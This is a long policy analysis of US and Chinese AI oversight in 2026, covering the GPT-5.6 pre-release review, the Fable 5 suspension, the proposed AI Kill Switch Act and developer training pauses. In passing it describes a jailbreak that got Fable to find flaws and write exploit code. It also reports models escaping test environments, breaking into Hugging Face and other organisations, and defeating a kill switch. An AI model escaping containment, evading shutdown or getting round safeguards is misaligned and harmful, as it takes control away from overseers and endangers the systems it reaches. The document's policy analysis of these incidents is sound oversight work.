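Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the review. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished on time but did not describe the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

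Officials showed the framework to selected technology companies in August but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays their argument that secrecy strengthens the largest companies. Companies that know the rules can start preparing for the tests during training, rather than risk learning of a problem only when they are ready to launch.

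*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that congressional Democrats were still asking for the framework's text on 6 October. A week later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. It appears to have remained secret since then.

The administration's latest step was a meeting on 3 December about the separate White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and aimed to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Both measures concern the companies' internal controls. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* criticizes the accord for not specifying when, how and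 on what grounds the government may intervene.

### GPT-5.6 as a test case

Government officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026, before the framework was ready. They had to improvise, so the case shows how they used their influence but not how the finished framework works.

By late June, OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources for this account, says this was the first time the US government had asked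 an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI started the preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer, which OpenAI had not expected. By comparison, Anthropic chose about 50 organisations for its preview of Mythos in April and announced an expansion to about 200 in June.

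In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI said customers first needed clearance from the government.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had agreed to a broad launch (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

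### What the GPT-5.6 review tested

OpenAI published much more about its own testing than the government did about CAISI's. It used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are instructions that get around a model's safeguards in many situations. The search would take 1,000 of these chips about 29 days, so an agency without large computing resources could hardly repeat it during a 30-day review.

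OpenAI also had outside experts try to defeat the safeguards. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found software flaws and some building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities, but conceded that such thresholds cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

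OpenAI did not mention in its announcement whether anyone tested the model with its safeguards removed, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the model's apparent safety depended on filters that an attacker might get around.

Altman later said that officials had raised concerns and that OpenAI had made "many changes" in response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’*. If so, the review was more than a formality. But he gave no details of the changes (Fortune, 2026), so they could have been anything from major new safeguards to small adjustments with little effect on the model's safety.

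### Why a voluntary review became binding in effect

The government probably could not have legally required OpenAI to wait. Just Security points out that the order invokes no law that would allow a mandatory permit, and expects that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt to impose one. A request needs no legal basis because the company can refuse it.

The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI was not really free to refuse. On 12 June, two weeks before the preview, the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. The think tank calls this an implicit threat to every later frontier model and the result "de facto licensing", meaning licensing in practice without a law that establishes it.

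The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day the preview began, even though one of these think tanks leans left and the other leans right.

The White House denies that it approves models and says companies submit them voluntarily. Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI did not cooperate only out of fear. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI itself said that accepting a short preview offered the best path to a broad release.

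Both accounts can be partly true. OpenAI may have shared the model willingly at first and then accepted much stricter limits than it wanted because refusing seemed too risky. It had planned to offer the model to everyone on 26 June, and it objected publicly to making government control of access "the long-term default". No public document shows that officials threatened the company, but they may not have needed to, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

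The process was also hard to challenge in court because it was formally voluntary. A developer that agrees to a request has no order for a judge to overturn. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### The criteria nobody published

GPT-5.6 went through its review without any public standard for passing. In July, HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the procedures, standards and definitions were still unpublished. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the administration itself did not seem to know what would make it comfortable releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

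Officials have a good reason to keep the tasks in a cyber test secret. If the tasks became public, developers could train their models to pass the test, and attackers might learn which kinds of attack the government considers most dangerous. That does not justify hiding the deadlines, the required safeguards, the rules for choosing partners or the reasons for a decision, which officials could publish without revealing the tasks.

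The choice of partners is especially open to abuse. Mondaq notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing them, even though early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration granting early access before an election to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials misused the GPT-5.6 list. A published rule, such as priority for companies that maintain critical infrastructure, would make misuse easier to detect.

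### China's assessment and registration

China has required a review before public release since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most general-purpose chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal deployment.

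The developer prepares the assessment and submits it to the cyberspace office of its province, which forwards it to the national Cyberspace Administration. Chinese law calls the final step a filing rather than a licence, but a provider may not offer a covered service to the public until it has completed the process. American officials also avoid the word "licence", but Chinese developers can look up the legal basis and much of the standard.

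TC260-003, a technical document issued in 2024, requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and violations of privacy. When they test a model on a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of questions from a set it should not answer and no more than 5% from a set it should answer. The 5% limit discourages developers from passing the test by making a model refuse everything.

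These requirements mainly test what a chatbot says to ordinary users. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which would be far too many if those answers explained how to make a biological weapon. A model may also fail for discussing forbidden political topics, which poses no physical danger. The American review focuses on cyber abilities, so a model could easily pass one country's review and fail the other's.

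China's rules also show that public criteria do not guarantee a fair decision. Censorship is one of the review's main purposes, and officials have room to interpret broad terms such as "socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration's public lists included 302 registered services by the end of 2024, but they do not show which developers failed or why.

### What 30 days cost

The research organisation Epoch AI found that the leading AI model keeps its lead for a median of about 49 days. A 30-day delay would take up about 61% of that time, and the 90 days in the rejected draft would have been almost twice the median lead. GPT-5.6's 13 days of restricted access equal about 27% of it.

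These percentages apply only if the review delays one developer and not its rivals. Suppose developer A is ready on day 0 and developer B is ready with a better model on day 49. If a 30-day review delays only A, its lead shrinks from 49 days to 19. If the review delays both, A releases on day 30 and B on day 79, so A still leads for 49 days, though the public waits an extra 30 days for each model.

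The main competitive risk to a developer therefore comes from rivals that avoid the review, such as foreign companies or domestic ones that decline to take part. The seven-week lead is a median, so half of leads are shorter. A model that would have led for four weeks could lose its entire lead during a 30-day review.

Running the review during the developer's own final tests can reduce the delay. If those tests take three weeks and the government gets access on the first day, a 30-day review adds only nine days, or 18% of a typical lead. But the model may change during those weeks, and the reviewers could approve a version that the developer no longer plans to release. They would then have to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

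Delay also affects customers. OpenAI complained that restricted access kept its best tools from people who defend computer systems. This is a real harm when a model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, as OpenAI believes GPT-5.6 Sol is. A developer can reduce the harm with a preview that gives defenders access first, so they have time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool.

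### Which updates need a new review

Developers change their models often, and a full review of every change would be impractical. If a developer updates its model every two weeks and each review takes 30 days, two newer versions will be waiting when the first review ends. Executive Order 14409 does not specify which changes make a model new.

A rule based on the model's name would be easy to apply but often wrong. OpenAI restricted all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the mid-range Terra, which it says performs about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5. A developer could also avoid such a rule by calling a much more capable model a minor update.

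A rule that covered only new weights would miss improvements that need no further training. For example, GPT-5.6 came with a setting that lets the model reason for longer and a mode that lets it divide work among several copies of itself. A developer could add such features after a review.

A model that fails a timed attack during the review might succeed later on faster chips. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark with time limits of two and six hours. It used a service faster than its public one, and some attempts that finished in time would have exceeded the limits at the public speed. OpenAI also planned to offer GPT-5.6 Sol on much faster hardware in July.

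Safeguards can change too, as when OpenAI planned to use feedback from the preview to block fewer legitimate requests. This would make the model more useful, but looser filters may also let more attacks through. Reviewers who tested the original filters would not know how well the new ones work.

A practical rule would match the review to the change. Training a new base model or publishing weights would require a full review. More computing power per task, new tools or looser safeguards would require a short retest of the abilities they could affect. For minor corrections, the developer would only have to notify the agency. The developer should be able to tighten safeguards immediately, since waiting for permission to fix a known weakness would leave the public exposed.

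Retests should compare the model with the last version that passed a full review, because small improvements add up. If ten updates each raise a model's score by 3%, the total increase is 34%, though no single update would exceed a limit of 5%. The agency would also need a log of all changes and should check some at random, since otherwise the developer alone would decide which updates count as minor.

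## Stopping a model that is already in use

Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched on 9 June 2026. Three days after the launch, officials who had learned of a way around the safeguards forced the model offline. A stop order like this needs a procedure that runs from the first report of a danger to the model's return.

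### From the first report to the restart

A stop order usually starts with a report from a customer, an outside researcher or the developer itself. Someone independent then has to reproduce the problem with the same version of the model and the same instructions. Investigators should also test older models on the same task, because stopping the newest one removes little danger if the older ones can do it too.

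Records of an incident can disappear while officials deliberate. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks on the safeguards. If a company with that policy noticed an incident after 20 days and reported it 15 days later, the records might already be gone. Officials can immediately order a developer to preserve its records, since this doesn't interrupt anyone's service.

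An order to stop a model needs a legal basis that sets out who may issue it, what they must show first and how the developer can challenge it. The order should name the versions, functions and users it covers. The developer has to close every route to the model, including access resold by cloud companies, and an inspector should check that it has done so. Users need to know what has stopped and what they can use instead, though officials may have to keep the details of an attack secret.

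Officials should also specify in the order which fault the developer must fix before restarting the model, which test the repair must pass and who will run that test. Otherwise officials can add unrelated demands while the model is offline.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's action to a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

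Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, quotes an unnamed White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

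The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern on Friday 12 June. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and it disabled both models that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The order barred foreign nationals from using the two models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. American citizens could legally have continued, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them, since a billing address or a computer's location does not establish citizenship. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access, too many to check in one evening. It could ensure that no foreign national used the models only by shutting them down for everyone.

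The ban also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. An order like this can stop risky internal use, but it may also exclude engineers the company needs to fix the fault.

Export controls were a poor fit for the purpose. The Atlantic Council explains that they normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but this order covered every use by a whole class of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

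Talks on 15 June ended without an agreement, as The Deep Dive reports in *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft followed.

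### Was the model dangerous?

Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on other models and concluded that it gave attackers nothing new. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of the flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

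Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government published no evidence that outsiders could use to check it. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, another part of the department stopped a model whose safeguards CAISI's researchers rated highly.

Governments and developers have no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much more an attacker could do with it than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

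By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria but might score high on the others. The company describes it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which takes little skill. Officials could reasonably have worried that safeguards that failed against such a simple request would also fail elsewhere. That worry was a reason to test the model urgently, but it was weak evidence for withdrawing the model from everyone for 19 days.

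### The terms of the return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote a letter, which Reuters saw, setting out the terms for lifting the controls on Anthropic's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

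Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments go far beyond the fault Amazon found. Anthropic had reason to accept them, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors might have avoided a company whose main product the government could switch off.

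Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. No law required such approval. The suspension thus gave the government a say over the model's return that it had not formally had over its launch.

The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, though Anthropic says such an answer may not be detailed enough to help. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

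When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws, so the repair kept Fable from doing something Opus 4.8 could still do. This suggests that either the original danger was small or the repair did not remove it.

### Fable 5 as a test of an emergency brake

The government's suspension order took a model with a huge number of users offline within hours, although Anthropic had earlier refused to withdraw it. But Anthropic controlled every copy and obeyed the order as soon as it arrived, so the case does not show how quickly officials could stop a developer that refused or a model that resisted shutdown.

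The order was fast but imprecise. It cut off all users' access to two models because officials were worried about one technique. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to disable most cybersecurity work in Fable until it had a better filter. That would still have inconvenienced programmers, but other customers could have kept using the model.

The case also left developers without a standard for future cases. Anthropic argued that requiring every developer to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. The company still supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided a law defines a transparent and fair process. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to restrict a model only after CAISI has made a written finding against it. It also warns that developers may stop sharing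 information with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to a shutdown.

### Degrees of stopping

Switching a model off for everyone is the most drastic of several measures. Each has a different weakness.

| Measure | Who loses something | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slower service | All users | An attacker can often wait longer than a hospital can |
| One function withdrawn | Users who need that function | Attackers may get the same help by asking differently |
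| Some customers removed | Users whom the order names or describes | They may get in through someone else's account |
| Full suspension | All users | Services that depend on the model fail |

Slowing the service gives investigators more time. An attack that takes the model two hours would take 20 hours at a tenth of the speed. A cap on attempts can help more. An attack that works 5% of the time is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts, but has only a 23% chance of succeeding within five. But a cap of five attempts per account does little if the attacker can open 20 accounts, which would allow 100 attempts in total.

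Developers already withdraw individual functions from models in use. For example, Fable passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet rely on Fable for their work. Removing customers works best when investigators have traced an attack to particular accounts. Banning users of a particular nationality is harder because developers don't normally record nationality.

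A full suspension can mean ending customers' access or stopping the model from running anywhere. Ending customers' access is enough when the danger comes from outside users, and the developer's own staff can still run the model. If the model itself is acting against its developer's instructions, the developer has to stop running it internally too.

In the first hours, officials may not know which measure will be enough. They could begin with a brief full suspension and move to a milder measure once investigators have located the fault. The Fable case followed roughly this course, but the full suspension lasted two weeks. Selected organisations then got access, and the model later returned to general use with a stricter filter.

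### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power designed for AI models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, the sponsors also cite the Fable suspension, call export law an awkward tool and claim that 86% of voters support a guaranteed way to shut models down.

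The bill covers models whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A strict reading could exclude a new model like Fable 5, which had no revenue the year before. A broader reading would count revenue from a company's earlier models. The Department of Homeland Security could settle the question, because it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

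Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all access to it, block particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling a function or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to issue an emergency order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither adviser could block the order, so it would need only one official's approval. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, requires an evaluator, a department and a judge to act before a model stops.

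The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence, and report to Congress. Keeping the weights lets investigators reproduce the fault later, but the company must continue to protect a dangerous file from theft.

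A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended model behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. These thresholds are lower than those in Anthropic's bill, but that bill would let a judge act on a foreseeable risk before anyone dies. Other covered incidents require no damage, including cases where a model interferes with its own shutdown, hides its abilities from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

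This trigger would probably not have covered Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in its safeguards, but there was no sign that the model had caused serious damage or escaped control. The bill also excludes events during structured testing, including "red-teaming" (simulated attacks in a controlled environment).

The testing exclusion also makes it unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the models escaped. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so the unreleased model might still fall outside it. Congress could fix both problems by covering internal models and excluding a test only while its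 effects stay inside the test environment.

### The bill's prospects in December 2026

In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and it appears not to have moved since. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends. Lawmakers returned on 30 November with only three working weeks left and also had to fund the government and pass the annual defence bill, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill by the end of the year, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the Congress that convenes on 3 January.

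Lieu will have more influence then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. Moran will help lead a new bipartisan group of lawmakers that plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in mandatory kill switches in both parties but considers the timing of any law uncertain.

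A presidential veto could still defeat the bill. The podcast host Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract enough votes to override a veto, which would take 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so even if they all voted in favour, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### What no order can recall

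A stop order works only on copies run by someone under the authority's control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can slow their spread by making websites remove the file and cloud companies stop hosting it, but they cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. Lieu spoke of "closed-weight models" when he urged Congress in August to pass his bill, according to his office's record of a television interview (2026).

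Two equally dangerous models can cause very different amounts of damage, depending on whether the developer can shut them down. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage a day and investigators discover this after 20 days. If the developer hosts the model, the developer can shut it down then and limit the damage to $200 million. If people have downloaded the weights and use them for two years, the damage reaches $7.3 billion.

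Under the formula for unclear test results, the standard for publishing a model's weights should be much stricter than the standard for a hosted release. If an unnecessary delay costs $300 million, waiting is worthwhile before a hosted release when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 60%, and before publishing the weights when it exceeds 4%. The actual damage might fall over time as defenders fix the flaws the model can exploit, or rise because anyone with the weights can train the model to ignore its safeguards.

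Publishing a model's weights therefore needs the strictest release gate, with explicit consent from both keyholders. They could also require the developer to host the model for several months first. Outsiders found the weakness in Fable's safeguards within days of its launch, and Anthropic could still fix the problem because it held the weights. A waiting period would expose the model to far more people than a testing team could, though it would not reveal every danger.

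Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that fewer people get them and the developer may not know. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, though he offers no direct evidence. If a hostile government already has a copy, a full suspension takes the model away from that government's victims without stopping the stolen copy. Officials who suspect a theft should consider letting defenders keep their access.

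### The harm of stopping

The Fable order cut off access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, including for organisations that had it specifically to find flaws before attackers did. Other businesses can build a model into customer service, programming or medical administration, and these services may fail without warning if the businesses lose access to it.

Defenders can prepare by keeping open-weight models that they can run themselves, as Hugging Face's response to the July attack shows. When its security team tried to analyse the attackers' records, commercial models refused for safety reasons, so the team used open-weight models on its own computers. Published weights are dangerous because nobody can switch the model off remotely, but this also makes them a dependable backup.

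A fallback model does not have to match the one it replaces, but customers should test it in advance on their most important tasks and keep enough computing capacity to run it. An older model from the same developer is convenient, and it was enough for some Fable users because Opus 4.8 stayed online. But such a model would not help if an order covered everything the developer sells. For critical services, a second supplier or a model on customers' own computers is safer.

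The Kill Switch Act would make officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write general rules for shutdown systems. For an emergency order, it requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident, and doesn't expressly mention the harm caused by stopping the model. Officials could address both the incident and that harm by giving essential services a short time to switch to a backup, unless the model is an immediate danger to those services.

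Using the brake can also make later orders less effective. After the Fable suspension, European lawmakers described American control over access as a "kill switch" and urged the European Union to secure its own AI supply. If foreign customers move to models that no American official can stop, a later order will protect fewer people.

### Drills

A shutdown system that nobody has tried may fail when it is needed, and a drill could reveal the fault before an emergency. Suppose a developer offers a model through its own service and three cloud companies, and each of the four has an independent 95% chance of cutting off access correctly at the first attempt. All four will succeed only about 81% of the time.

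The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down, but it doesn't explicitly require drills. The department could add them to its rules. A useful drill would measure how long the last copy takes to stop answering, whether records survive and how many customers move to their fallback. The company could begin with internal users or a small region to limit disruption.

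Officials need practice too. In the Fable case, an exercise with a made-up jailbreak might have shown that Anthropic could not separate users by nationality. Officials could then have chosen a narrower order, or at least known beforehand that their order would affect everyone.

### An expiry date for emergency orders

Emergency orders to stop a model need an expiry date because officials may have little reason to restore it quickly. The Atlantic Council proposes that an order expire after 30 days unless officials renew it with new evidence. Officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before issuing an order, and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours.

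The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable suspension, which ended after 19 days. Under the 72-hour limit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, the order would have lapsed on the evening of 15 June unless officials had asked a court to extend it. They would have had to defend their evidence to a judge on the day their talks with Anthropic failed. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for a restart, so an order could remain in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it.

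A short deadline carries the opposite risk, that a dangerous model could return because an official missed a filing date. The Atlantic Council's demand for new evidence could also end a justified order, because if the developer has repaired nothing, the danger remains but there may be nothing new to report. It would be better to make officials repeat the original test on the current version of the model before each renewal. They could extend the order only if the attack still worked.

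## Pausing training and internal use

A model can cause harm before its developer releases it. The July attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so neither a release gate nor an order to withdraw a public model would have prevented it. Preventing such harm requires a brake on training or on what the developer's own staff may do with a new model.

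### Why a gate at release comes too late

Developers train models to run programs and use other software, so a model can reach outside systems as soon as the barriers around it fail. The developer may not notice for a long time. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that this access came to light only after the Hugging Face attack. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

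Thieves can steal a model before its release, because a complete copy of the weights exists as soon as training ends. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how many of them a thief could have used. Amodei considers the number typical of what AI-assisted searches are finding across the industry.

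A new model can also help build its successor. Anthropic said in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Business Standard notes that METR named AI assistance in development as one reason. If staff spend three months using a new model to help build its successor before the company asks to release the new model, refusing the release does not undo that work. A hidden fault, such as a tendency to cheat on tests, could carry over if the model writes its successor's training data or grades the successor's answers.

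Amodei therefore wants the law to require a risk assessment before a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and to let regulators block either step. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits of these assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a reluctant company could not manipulate.

### The pauses of 2026

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports two pauses at OpenAI within three months. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributes the August pause to an unreleased model escaping its test environment. Axios reported that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that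 the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September and reports that a kill switch failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which fits the later date.

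Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. No such incident prompted its November delay.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who decided | Who checked |
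|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A model escaped from a test | Reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research examined the escape |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI | OpenAI before the restart, METR and Redwood Research after it |
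| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | The public release planned for October | No end date | OpenAI | OpenAI's own researchers |
| Anthropic, summer | Models broke into outside systems during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November | None | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic, which will decide in January whether to extend the delay |

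In every case the model's developer decided to stop, and as far as the companies have disclosed, nobody else had to agree before they resumed. Before restarting in September, OpenAI tested its systems by having AI agents look for ways out of them. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company fixed the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without internet access.

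METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier. If OpenAI had needed their approval to resume, and their search had taken as long, the pause would have lasted 32 days instead of 11. The August restart was also early in hindsight, because the September escape happened 23 days after the largest run resumed.

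The word "pause" covers very different measures. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public by shelving it, but that alone did not stop employees from using it. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. A company can also keep improving an existing model while it delays pretraining the next.

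None of these pauses obliged a rival to stop. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom Bunker. Under a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, by contrast, a developer that found a dangerous ability would notify the others, who would also pause related work, and all would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

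### Anthropic's 14-day wait and the proposed 60 to 90 days

Under the waiting period that Anthropic announced on 30 November, staff may not use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training. Mathur adds that they may use it for security, alignment and other safety work once the company clears it for internal use.

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and would keep this cycle from speeding up without limit.

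To see how the limit works, suppose the first new generation takes 180 days to develop, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because AI does more of the work. Five generations then take 349 days. The table adds a wait before each generation and assumes that all capability research stops during the wait.

| Waiting period | Time for five generations | Most generations possible in a year |
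|---|---|---|
| None | 349 days | No limit |
| 14 days | 419 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 649 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 799 days | 4 |

Research continues during the wait because staff can still use the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, staff get as much done in 14 days with the old model as in 9.3 days with the new one, so the wait sets research back by only 4.7 days. A 90-day wait would set it back by 30 days. The setback grows as models improve faster. If the new model made research 10 times as fast, a 14-day wait would set it back by 12.6 days. The rule therefore has little effect on slow progress and a much larger one on the sudden acceleration that Amodei fears.

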